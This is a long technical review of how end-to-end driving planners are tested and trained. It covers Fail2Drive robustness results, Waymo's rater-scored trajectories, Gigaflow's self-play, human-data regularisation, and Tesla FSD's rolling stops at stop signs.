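Of the learned planners, PlanT 2.0 had the best score on ordinary routes and the largest drop in score. The simulator gives it exact object positions, so poor detection can't explain the drop. Among the planners that use sensors, SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, had the largest drop despite its pretraining on images and text. Orion also contains a language model, and its score dropped the least, but it failed almost half of the ordinary routes.

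For a closer look, Gerstenecker and colleagues kept only the four planners that drove reliably on ordinary routes. They combined driving score and success rate into a harmonic mean, which is zero if either of the two is zero. The changes in this combined score differ greatly between categories:

| Planner | Ignoring | Slowing or stopping | Steering around | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | +4.1% | −5.6% | −27.1% | −46.6% |
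| SimLingo | −5.9% | −9.0% | −32.2% | −64.2% |
| TransFuser++ | −2.2% | −7.8% | −30.6% | −43.9% |
| PlanT 2.0 | −13.7% | −6.2% | −44.4% | −59.7% |
| Average | −4.4% | −7.2% | −33.6% | −53.6% |

The planners mostly still slowed for unfamiliar things, but they did much worse when they had to steer around one, and worst when they needed a new kind of behaviour.

### A blocked road, a wall and people walking in the lane

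In one class of scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, whereas in training there had always been a way past an obstacle. The car only has to stop and wait, because the simulator removes the obstacle after 60 seconds. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5 per cent and TransFuser++'s by 26.7 per cent, the smallest fall of the four. In one run, TransFuser++ hit a vehicle across the road because of a planning failure. It had correctly detected the vehicle but planned to continue at full speed.

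In another class, a large wall stands across the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road printed on it. All four planners' scores fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo's failure was one of perception, since it planned a path along the printed road and identified a car in the photograph.

But the photograph can't explain all the failures. One of the walls shows only bricks, and a combined score of zero means that no planner succeeded at any wall. PlanT 2.0 has no cameras, so a picture could not have caused its failure. TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it, and still failed to react. In another run, SimLingo responded to the wall by trying to change lanes to get around it, and crashed.

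The third case is a small group of pedestrians walking ahead in the car's lane. The car should follow slowly or overtake safely. Planners often got too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87 per cent of runs. It planned to slow down, so it had probably detected something ahead, but it often described a car or cyclist that was not there. This looks like a perception error, but SimLingo's descriptions may not match what its driving output depends on, so this case doesn't separate perception from planning as clearly as the blocked road does.

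Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the planners lack fallback behaviour. A cautious human driver who can't make sense of a scene slows down or stops, but these planners usually kept following the lane, which they had done most often in training.

### Familiar objects as shortcuts

The researchers attribute many of the failures to shortcut learning, in which a planner relies on misleading cues. Causal confusion is one form of it. CARLA's construction sites, for example, always have the same warning sign and traffic cones, so a planner can learn to change lanes when it detects those objects without learning to avoid whatever is in its lane.

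To test this, Gerstenecker and colleagues removed parts of the construction site. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero, while SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones. When only the large warning sign remained, its score fell from 100 to zero, although it received the sign's exact position. It also made the opposite mistake, swerving widely around a single mailbox that was not in its way. The mailbox stood on the centre line, roughly where a cone would stand at a construction site.

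Completely new obstacles were harder still. The four planners scored between 11 and 23, even when the objects were large and in plain view. In one example, the obstacle shows up clearly in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the learned perception network draws no box around it. Better detection alone would probably not have been enough, since PlanT 2.0 scored only 11.7 when given objects' exact positions.

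Other shortcuts were less damaging:

- TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often detected a parked car but reported the usual angle when it stood at an odd one. They sometimes got past it anyway.
- Both were more likely to react to deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles.
- SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did. In standard CARLA scenarios of this type, only emergency vehicles do so.

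Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, suggest one way such shortcuts arise. Many end-to-end systems turn camera images into a detailed grid of features seen from above (100 by 100 cells in this study) and let the planner use all of it. The researchers found that their planner often focused on distant or hidden cells irrelevant to the drive, and they suspect it had memorised landmarks.

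They then left out the cells at the far left and right and merged the rest into 375 patches. The success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 36 to 57 per cent, but the average distance from the expert's trajectory hardly changed (1.45 against 1.43 metres), so an open-loop test would not have revealed the problem. Merging the cells further, into 240 patches, lowered the success rate to 41 per cent, presumably because the planner lost detail it needed. BevAD, the planner they built on these findings, was later tested on Fail2Drive too.

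### What the comparison can't show

The rule-based PDMLite-F2D lost only 1.7 per cent of its combined score, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle these scenarios, and the simulator gives it exact positions. Its score shows that the routes are solvable, but it isn't good evidence that rules in general handle unfamiliar situations well. A fair test of rules would use PDM-Lite without the extension, and their results don't include one. Rules can fail outside the situations their designers planned for, as PDM-Closed's did on interPlan.

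The pairs are also less alike in the category with the largest fall. A zebra replaces a pedestrian, so the car has to brake on both routes. But the blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians in the lane are each paired with a route that has no special hazard, and the fourth class adds a crossing pedestrian to an ordinary construction site. The average fall of 53.6 per cent therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and a harder task. The fall of 33.6 per cent for steering around obstacles is better evidence of shortcut learning, because the ordinary route also contains an obstacle.

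The result for each class rests on about six pairs of routes on average. All the routes are simulated, and the planners learned to drive mostly or entirely in CARLA, which has few kinds of obstacle and includes pedestrians only when a scenario needs them. The drops in performance may therefore reflect narrow training data as much as any general weakness of learned planners. Training on millions of real miles would include far more variety.

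Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer to real roads, but they argue that a planner must be robust in CARLA before it can be robust in reality. That is reasonable for planners trained in CARLA, but one trained on real images might fail there only because the graphics look different. Waymo's recalls show that real driverless cars have had trouble with closed lanes too, but Fail2Drive can't show how often this happens.

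### Later planners and an added fallback

Several newer planners have since been tested on Fail2Drive. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first four results below, and *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports the last.

| Planner | Sensors | Language pretraining | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | Camera and lidar | No | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |
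| TFv6 | Camera and lidar | No | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
| BevAD | Six cameras | No | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| BLUE | One camera | Yes | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| SparseDriveV2 | Cameras | No | 74.0% | 52.7% | 28.8% |

The best of them, BridgeDrive, succeeds on 75 per cent of the changed routes, up from 61 per cent for the best planner in the original study. But the planners' performance still falls by almost as large a proportion as before when the routes are changed.

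*AutoAgent0* adds the missing fallback from outside, without retraining the planner. Separate detectors and a language model build a second picture of the scene, and a set of rules checks each proposed trajectory against it. If no trajectory passes, a general-purpose language model picks a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, going around or reversing. The rules check that manoeuvre as well, and the language model revises it if it fails. The researchers added these parts to SparseDriveV2 one at a time and averaged the results over ordinary and changed routes:

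| System | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rule check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the second picture of the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with exact object positions | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule check alone prevented most collisions, but it lowered the success rate because a car often fails to finish its route if all it can do is stop. The last row shows that better perception helps once a system has a range of responses. This complements the result for PlanT 2.0, which had exact positions but often had no suitable response.

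On the changed routes, the full system raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 52.7 to 81.0 per cent. Some of this gain may come from extra detectors for pedestrians and fixed obstacles, which the researchers trained for the Fail2Drive tests. The language model takes seconds to choose a recovery manoeuvre.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher scores. Its system surrounds an unchanged planner with programmed skills, such as passing an obstacle or timing a merge, and a small vision-language model proposes when to use them. Averaged over ordinary and changed routes, the system raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.2 to 92.0 per cent. However, coding agents had revised the skills using records of drives on Fail2Drive's routes. This gave the system the same advantage as PDMLite-F2D, and the benchmark's rules forbid training on those routes. Before that revision,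 SimLingo reached 80.0 per cent with the system, a better measure of how it handles unfamiliar scenes.

### Does language pretraining help?

The evidence from 2026 so far suggests that vision-language-action models have no advantage here, although in principle they should, because the internet images used to pretrain them probably included hay bales and crocodiles. The three planners that do best on the changed routes without outside help were all trained without language.

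The closest comparison is between BevAD and BLUE, which is SimLingo with an added switch for its language output. Both use only cameras and learned from PDM-Lite's driving, and they do equally well on ordinary routes. On the changed routes, BevAD succeeds 68.7 per cent of the time and BLUE 59.0 per cent. But language isn't the only difference between them, because BevAD has six cameras to BLUE's one and starts from a general pretrained image network.

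AutoMoT, another vision-language-action model, builds on TransFuser++'s perception. In Huang and colleagues' results, it succeeds on 75 per cent of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 67 per cent for TransFuser++. On Fail2Drive, however, it averages 64.0 per cent over both kinds of route, compared with 69.8 per cent for TransFuser++. *AutoMoT* (2026) found that training the language model further on driving data brought only marginal gains in planning and could make a model worse at generalising.

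Ling and colleagues tested whether producing written reasoning while driving helps, which is a separate question from whether pretraining on language does. They ran SimLingo on Bench2Drive with and without its written reasoning. The reasoning improved driving on 14.5 per cent of routes, made it worse on 23.6 per cent and had no clear effect on the rest. BLUE's switch turns the reasoning on only when it is likely to help, which raised SimLingo's success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes from 55 to 59 per cent.

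There is some evidence that using language helps. In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) used one vision-language model to reason about the scene and give a second model, which drives, detailed instructions such as to slow down and move slightly right. The system scored 8.04 points higher than SimLingo on 11 rare types of Bench2Drive scenario. However, the training data included those types, so the result shows better handling of rare situations, not unfamiliar ones. The system also takes 2.51 seconds to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 35 metres.

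In the most controlled comparison, language pretraining made little difference overall. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same type of planner on NAVSIM with either a language-pretrained or a vision-only image network. The two versions performed similarly in most scenes, with the language-pretrained one clearly better in 257 and the vision-only one in 253. The language-pretrained version did better in complex scenes with a lot of interaction, and the vision-only version in simple ones that mainly required judging space. NAVSIM's scenes come from ordinary city driving, so this doesn't show which version would cope better with a wall across the road.

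Language models have helped more clearly as occasional advisers. *AutoAgent0*'s success rate was 74 per cent without recovery manoeuvres and 73 per cent when it picked them at random. The rate rose to 77 per cent when a language model chose the manoeuvres, and to 83.4 per cent when the model also set the details and revised rejected manoeuvres. When Huang and colleagues replaced their vision-language model with decision trees, successes fell from 60 to 50 on 62 Bench2Drive routes. In *AutoAgent0*, the relatively small Qwen3.5-9B caused more collisions than the two larger models tested, and its output more often included things that were not there.

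## Waymo's rated trajectories and Gigaflow: what counts as human-like driving

A car succeeds on a Fail2Drive route if it finishes without an infraction, whether or not a person would have driven that way. Researchers who set out to measure human-likeness mean at least four different things by it:

- The plan is close to what one recorded driver did. Displacement error measures this cheaply, because every recording already contains the answer.
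- The driving is statistically like the range of things that drivers do. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, want this for simulated traffic, because tests among unrealistic drivers can miss a planner's faults.
- Human judges prefer it. Judges can accept several good responses to one situation, and they can mark down a recorded driver who reacted late or broke the law.
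- Other road users can predict it. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Like Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Traffic Scenarios*, argue that drivers can then anticipate the car from experience, which makes the road safer.

Suppose a cyclist wobbles near the kerb. Most drivers swing wide, some brake and follow, and the recorded driver squeezed past. A plan to squeeze past matches the recording. Simulated traffic is statistically realistic if its cars swing wide, brake and squeeze past about as often as real drivers do. Judges may give full marks to both swinging wide and braking. An oncoming driver mainly needs the car to show early which it will do.

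### How Waymo chose and rated rare situations

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving segments for testing end-to-end systems in rare situations. The researchers used rules and a language model to search the company's driving logs for events such as construction detours, cyclists losing control and furniture on the road. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those. That is roughly one mile in 3,000, or about four miles a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles annually.

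Existing scores handle these situations badly. A flock of birds has no neat box for a simulated car to collide with, and NAVSIM gives zero for leaving the road even when that is the right way to avoid a crash. Xu and colleagues therefore asked trained raters to judge possible responses:

1. A rater watches the segment and picks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the problem is visible and the car has begun to respond.
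2. A motion-prediction model proposes up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to about a dozen varied ones.
3. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be a good response.
4. Each of the three starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if several faults occur together.

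### The rater feedback score, with an example

A planner's trajectory will rarely coincide with a rated one, so the score allows some distance. Three seconds ahead, the plan may be 1 metre to the side of a rated trajectory and 4 metres ahead of or behind it. Five seconds ahead, the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. The limits are half as large below 1.4 metres per second and grow steadily to full size at 11 metres per second. At each of the two times, the plan scores

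$$\max_i\; s_i\times 0.1^{\max(d_i-1,\;0)},\qquad d_i=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{side}}}{\tau_{\text{side}}}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the raters' score for trajectory $i$, the $\Delta$ terms are the plan's distances from it, and the $\tau$ terms are the limits. A plan within the limits gets the full $s_i$. Beyond them, the score falls quickly, reaching a tenth of $s_i$ at twice the limit. The final score is the average over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

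Suppose a car travelling at 6.2 metres per second approaches a bus stopped in its lane, and raters give 10 to passing the bus, 7 to stopping behind it and 3 to a late swerve. At that speed, the limits shrink to three quarters of their full size: 0.75 metres to the side and 3 metres along the road at three seconds, then 1.35 and 5.4 metres at five seconds.

| Plan | Score at 3 seconds | Score at 5 seconds | Final score |
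|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the bus close to the rated path | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Passes, but is 2 metres too far left by the end | 10 | 3.3 | 6.65 |
| Stops behind the bus | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Copies the late swerve | 3 | 3 | 4 (the minimum) |
| Turns off into a side street | about 0 | about 0 | 4 (the minimum) |

The score allows as much error towards an obstacle as away from it, so a plan that would cause a crash can still score 10. If the top-rated path clears the bus by 50 centimetres, a plan that runs 70 centimetres closer would hit the bus but still be within the 75-centimetre limit.

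Xu and colleagues checked the score on versions of a simple planner. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they added training on rare situations, more cameras and repeated sampling, all of which should improve the planner. This check is fairly weak because it does not show that people would rank the planners' own trajectories in the same order.

### Displacement error, rater scores and added threats

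Across 19 planners submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard, displacement error and rater scores agreed only roughly. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors but a much lower rater score than most. HMVLM, a planner based on a vision-language model, had a larger error than many others, but raters scored it near the top. The recordings are also an imperfect standard of human driving, because in some segments Waymo's cars were driving themselves.

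The leading planner that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, Poutine, scored 7.99. Its developers had used the rater feedback score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a high score was to be expected. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, tested a reimplementation of it with a more direct question. Annotators compared each plan with the recorded drive and judged whether the plan added a threat, such as failing to yield to a cyclist. The researchers used 151 of Waymo's scenes and three planners, one of them their own (VMA):

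| Planner | Average displacement error over 5 seconds | Plans that add a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% |

Poutine, the planner closest to the recordings, added threats most often. The planners' errors differ by only 18 centimetres, so it means little that ranking them by error reverses their ranking by threats, but a low error clearly did not make Poutine safe. Within one planner's output, larger errors tended to go with more threats. This relationship was weaker across planners, much as Waymo's scaling study found displacement error useful within a single family of models.

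The rater feedback score did no better. Even among the highest-scoring plans, 40 per cent added a threat. In one scene, the recorded driver yielded to a cyclist but the top-rated trajectory did not, and a plan that copied that trajectory scored 10.

Sun and colleagues told annotators to count possible future dangers as well as immediate ones, so these percentages are not crash rates. They also argue that their measure identifies the same hard scenes for different planners. Poutine also added a threat in 73 per cent of the scenes where RAP did, whereas the lowest-rated tenth of scenes for each planner overlapped by only 25 per cent. But the threat scenes make up about half of the full set, and when the researchers compared the lowest-rated half for each planner, the overlap was 70 per cent. Most of the apparent advantage therefore comes from comparing groups of different sizes.

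### The realism score of Waymo's simulation challenge

Since 2023, Waymo has also run the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which tests simulated road users for the second meaning of human-likeness. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A model receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. Repeated simulations give a distribution of speeds, turns, distances and other measures, and the score reflects how probable the real behaviour is under that distribution. Unlike displacement error, the score doesn't penalise a model for sometimes turning left where the recorded driver went straight, as long as it also goes straight often enough.

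These are some of the results under the challenge's 2023 definitions, including those for Gigaflow, a planner from Apple that learned without human driving data:

| What controls the road users | Realism score | Speed part | Collision part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recording itself | 0.722 | 0.561 | 1.000 |
| InteractionFormer, trained on human driving | 0.659 | 0.429 | 0.959 |
| Gigaflow | 0.619 | 0.261 | 0.947 |
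| Wayformer, trained on human driving | 0.575 | 0.331 | 0.870 |
| Nothing: everyone stands still | 0.501 | 0.041 | 0.947 |
| Straight-line extrapolation | 0.324 | 0.157 | 0.411 |

A simulation in which nothing moves scores 0.501, because stationary cars rarely hit anything or leave the road. Gigaflow scores 0.619, only about halfway between that and the score for the recorded driving, although it beats some models trained on human data. It is weakest on speed.

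The score also rewards a model for reproducing the recording's faults. Gigaflow gained two points when Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added a little random noise to every simulated position to imitate sensor error. Some recorded road users also appear to collide or leave the road, and a model gets full marks only if its own road users do the same, but Gigaflow's reward penalises collisions and leaving the road.

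### How Gigaflow learned to drive

Gigaflow is the name of both the simulator and the planner trained in it. The simulator uses eight CARLA maps, which the developers stretched, skewed and mirrored into 128 variants. It runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors. Each world has up to 150 road users, all controlled by one small network. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs under $8,000.

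The planner receives privileged information: its own route, the lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users. It does not know those road users' destinations or priorities.

What they care about varies, because the simulator draws new reward weights for every road user at the start of each drive. The main terms are:

| Event | Reward | Range of the weight $w$ |
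|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | $+1$ | fixed |
| Hitting another road user at $v$ metres per second | $-(w+0.1v)$ | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | $-w$ | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | $-w$ | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration, steering or braking | $-w$ for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |

For a collision at 10 metres per second, the most careful drivers lose 4 points, as much as they gain from four waypoints, while the most reckless lose 1. Smaller terms reward driving along the lane, staying near its centre and keeping moving, and penalise reversing and wasting time. The network receives each road user's reward weights as an input, so it can drive cautiously or aggressively, and the developers can choose a cautious setting for tests.

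The simulator also varies the road users' size, from roughly that of a pedestrian to that of a large van, and how strongly they respond to throttle and steering. *SHRED* (2026) points out that they all follow the same vehicle dynamics, so a simulated pedestrian moves like a very small car. Up to 5 per cent of road users sometimes receive no information about other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. The others can't tell which these are, so they have to leave room for mistakes.

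Red lights never last longer than ten seconds in training. The planner gives less weight to later rewards, so if it had to wait much longer, it could score higher by running the light than by stopping.

### Gigaflow's results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one planner on three benchmarks without training it on any of their recordings:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result they list |
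|---|---|---|
| CARLA, long routes (Longest6) | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The CARLA result is the weakest evidence that the planner can handle new places, because it had trained on variants of CARLA's maps. The developers devised the Waymax score themselves, based on distance covered, collisions and departures from the road. On nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues reached 93.1 with a thousandth of Gigaflow's training data, so a score this high doesn't require training at that scale.

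In the Waymax results, which planner looks more human-like depends on whether that means staying close to the recorded drivers' paths or avoiding collisions. A planner trained by imitation was 2.26 metres from the recorded drivers on average and collided in 4.59 per cent of scenarios. Gigaflow was 5.87 metres away on average and collided in 0.43 per cent. Gigaflow's developers reviewed its 187 collisions in about 44,000 scenarios and judged five to be avoidable and its own fault. In most of the others, a simulated car drove into it or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

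Gigaflow's planner averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents in its test. For comparison, the developers put the US average at about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But every vehicle in the test was a copy of the same planner on a cautious setting, with exact positions and conventional traffic lights. The figure measures how well the copies drive around each other, and gives very little indication of how often the planner would crash among people.

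Gigaflow is closed-source, as Distelzweig and colleagues note, which makes its results hard to check. Sisask and colleagues used the same broad approach to train their Tartu planners. On three sets of CARLA routes, these scored between 17 and 30, while Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. The Tartu networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and trained only on the map of Tartu, so this was not an exact replication. Sisask and colleagues also found conflicting statements in the Gigaflow paper about whether its reward penalises running stop signs, which matters for deciding whether Gigaflow was taught to stop at them or learned to without a specific penalty.

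### Why self-play can produce human conduct, and when it doesn't

Simulated drivers in self-play face many of the same problems as people. They are rewarded for reaching a destination and penalized for crashing, and they don't know each other's intentions. Where two lanes merge, a car will eventually crash if it never yields and will hardly move if it always does. Taking turns works well for both lanes, and Gigaflow's cars learned to do this without any examples. They also learned to wait for a gap before turning left, to overtake a car that stops unexpectedly, and to make a three-point turn when the road ahead is blocked.

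These skills took a lot of training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. Early in training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. Later, those nearest the open lane got through, but cars from every lane merged reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of driving.

Sharing people's goals is not enough to make a planner drive like them when several conventions work equally well. Two cars meeting on an unmarked road can pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that nothing in self-play favours the side that people use. Cars that are all copies of one planner can also drive much closer together than human reaction times would allow, because each can rely on the others to respond as it would. The Tartu cars had settled on their own convention at junctions, where they avoided collisions but often ignored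 priority.

Gigaflow avoids some of these problems because its reward favours driving along the lane in the marked direction. Through the map and the reward, people specified which side of the road to use, so the planner did not discover this itself.

The Tartu tests help separate the driving habits that emerge from those that don't. The planner changed lanes before turning in all but one of the 128 tests that began in the wrong lane. But when a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, it stopped in only 39 per cent of 64 tests. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it usually drove through behind them, and it stopped before the crossing in just 14 per cent of tests. Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision, which is all the reward required, but a person on a crossing doesn't expect a car to do that.

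### Penalising distance from a human-trained policy

One remedy is to add more reward terms. Another is to keep the reward simple and penalise the planner for acting differently from people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky first trained a network by imitation on 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a planner by self-play to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

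$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. $\tau(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the human-trained network gives to action $a$ in situation $o$, and $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the planner gives to it. The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two agree and grows as they move further apart. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to this divergence.

Suppose the human-trained network keeps right on the unmarked road with probability 0.9. A planner that does the same gets no penalty. One that picks a side at random gets a penalty of 0.37, and one that keeps left nine times out of ten gets 1.76. The reward alone doesn't favour either side, so even a small penalty can be enough to make the planner favour the right. Where copying people would cause a crash, the reward can still outweigh the penalty.

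With $\lambda=0.06$, the planner's average distance from the recorded drivers fell from 1.32 to 0.54, while the share of cars reaching their goal fell by about one percentage point. When the planner drove among replayed human drivers in 10,000 unseen scenes, its collision rate fell from 27.3 to 14.7 per cent, but the rate at which it left the road rose from 7.0 to 9.3 per cent. The human-trained network reached its goal in only 44 per cent of those scenes when it drove by itself, but it was still useful as a guide to human driving habits.

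*SPACeR* uses a large model trained on human driving as the reference instead. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, went back to a small one and scaled up the self-play to about 63 years of driving. They compared their planner with plain self-play and with SMART, an imitation model:

| Planner | Human driving used | Realism score | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
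|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 0.680 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The most realistic model was not the safest. The penalty cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often. The share of drives that reached the goal with neither a collision nor a departure hardly changed, at 96.7 per cent without the penalty and 96.8 with it. (The self-play planners knew each recorded driver's destination, so their realism scores are not comparable with Gigaflow's.)

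The penalty also slowed the car. The planner trained by plain self-play finished a drive in 3.8 seconds on average, and the penalised planner took 6.4. Cornelisse and colleagues count this as an improvement, since people don't usually drive as fast as they can. In their videos, the penalised planner also left larger gaps and gave way more often. More human data did not make it more realistic, and in the 200 hardest scenes its at-fault collision rate was still 2.1 to 2.8 per cent.

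### Evidence from people

The evidence on whether people can predict these planners is indirect. Zhang and colleagues present predictability as an agreed advantage of human-like driving, but also mention a debate about whether automated cars need to drive like people. Both self-play studies with the penalty used replayed recordings in place of human drivers, and a replayed driver can't be surprised or misread the car's intentions. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their results would carry over to real roads.

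Waymo and Sun and colleagues both used human judges, who saw the trajectories on a screen rather than as passengers or other road users. Three of Sun and colleagues' five annotators were researchers on the project. These three gave the same label in 79 per cent of cases, which is good agreement for such a difficult judgement, although they had worked from an expanded guide with more examples. The other two had not received the same training and were less consistent. They found it hard to picture the car's motion from a line drawn over camera images. The scene could also be unclear, and some annotators accepted a plan that drifted left because they thought the street was one-way.

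## Tesla and the stop sign: human habits that break the law

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has rolled through stop signs, as many human drivers do, under two different designs, one in which engineers had written a rule that allowed it and another in which a network had learned to drive from recordings of people. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary streets, but it is a "Level 2" system, which means a human driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible for the car.

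### The rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla gave drivers who were testing FSD a function called "rolling stop". It let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which the company filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the conditions:

- The driver had enabled the function.
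- The car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- It had sufficient visibility.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop. The feature was programmed rather than learned, and engineers chose its speed and conditions. Drivers could select it. According to The Drive, the "Average" and "Assertive" driving profiles both came with a notice that the car might perform rolling stops.

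Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the function by software update in all 53,822 affected cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. NHTSA objected that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. The defect was in the function's design, since the software did what its designers intended.

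A year after that recall, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because FSD could still behave unsafely at intersections. Fortune (2023) lists examples including incomplete stops and driving straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla had not yet moved to its end-to-end network, so these faults can't have come from that network imitating human drivers.

### From written rules to recorded drivers

Isaacson (2023), in the chapter *Cars that learn from humans* of the biography *Elon Musk*, describes how Tesla moved from hand-written driving rules to a network trained to imitate human drivers. The older software detected lane markings, traffic lights and other road users, then applied rules such as stopping at a red light. Engineers first added a learned planner alongside these rules. By April 2023 they had a test car that relied on the imitation network, with few rules left. The network worked poorly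 until it had trained on at least a million video clips.

Musk demonstrated version 12 of FSD in a livestream in August 2023. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Musk's claim that it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. Version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code, and Musk said version 12 had almost none of it. At one stop sign, the car slowed down but crossed the painted line without stopping. It also almost ran a red light before Musk intervened.

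During the drive, Tesla's software chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that only 0.5 per cent of people stop at stop signs. Musk added that Tesla had specially trained the network to stop because regulators insisted on it. The figure is hard to interpret. Kothari presents it as the share of people who stop, while Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* presents it as the share who stop completely at *all* stop signs, which would exclude a driver who stops at nine signs out of ten. Neither account explains how Tesla measured it.

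The livestream also shows that a rolling stop is harder to remove from a learned planner than from a programmed one. Tesla could switch off the programmed version, but it had to change the learned planner's training, and the car still rolled past a sign.

### What selecting the examples changes

Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, told Isaacson that Tesla trained its network only on recordings in which people "handled a situation well". Employees called labelers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Musk later said, according to the news site Teslarati, that only about one mile in 10,000 was useful for training.

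This selection changes what the network imitates. Suppose that people take action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $p(a\mid s)$, and that labelers keep such an example with probability $g(s,a)$. A planner that copies the remaining examples perfectly will then choose actions in the proportions

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto p(a\mid s)\,g(s,a)$$

When nearly everyone breaks a rule, labelers must filter the recordings very thoroughly for a planner to learn to follow it. Tesla has not published its own numbers, but as an illustration, suppose drivers stopped completely in only five of 1,000 recorded approaches to stop signs. If labelers keep every recording, the planner stops 0.5 per cent of the time. If they keep all five full stops and discard 99 per cent of the rest, about ten rolling stops remain, and the planner still stops only a third of the time. For it to stop 99 per cent of the time, they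 could keep only about one rolling stop in 20,000.

The remaining examples may also be unusual, because people probably stop completely most often when a pedestrian is crossing or another car has priority. A network trained on those examples could learn to stop for the pedestrian and ignore the sign, which would be another case of causal confusion.

After this kind of filtering, "human-like" means choosing the things people sometimes do that a labeler approves of. This is closer to what human judges prefer than to statistical realism, which would mean driving as people usually do. The resulting driver may not resemble any real person. What counts as human-like also depends on the labelers' standard. The standard of a five-star Uber driver rewards pleasing passengers, who may not mind a smooth rolling stop.

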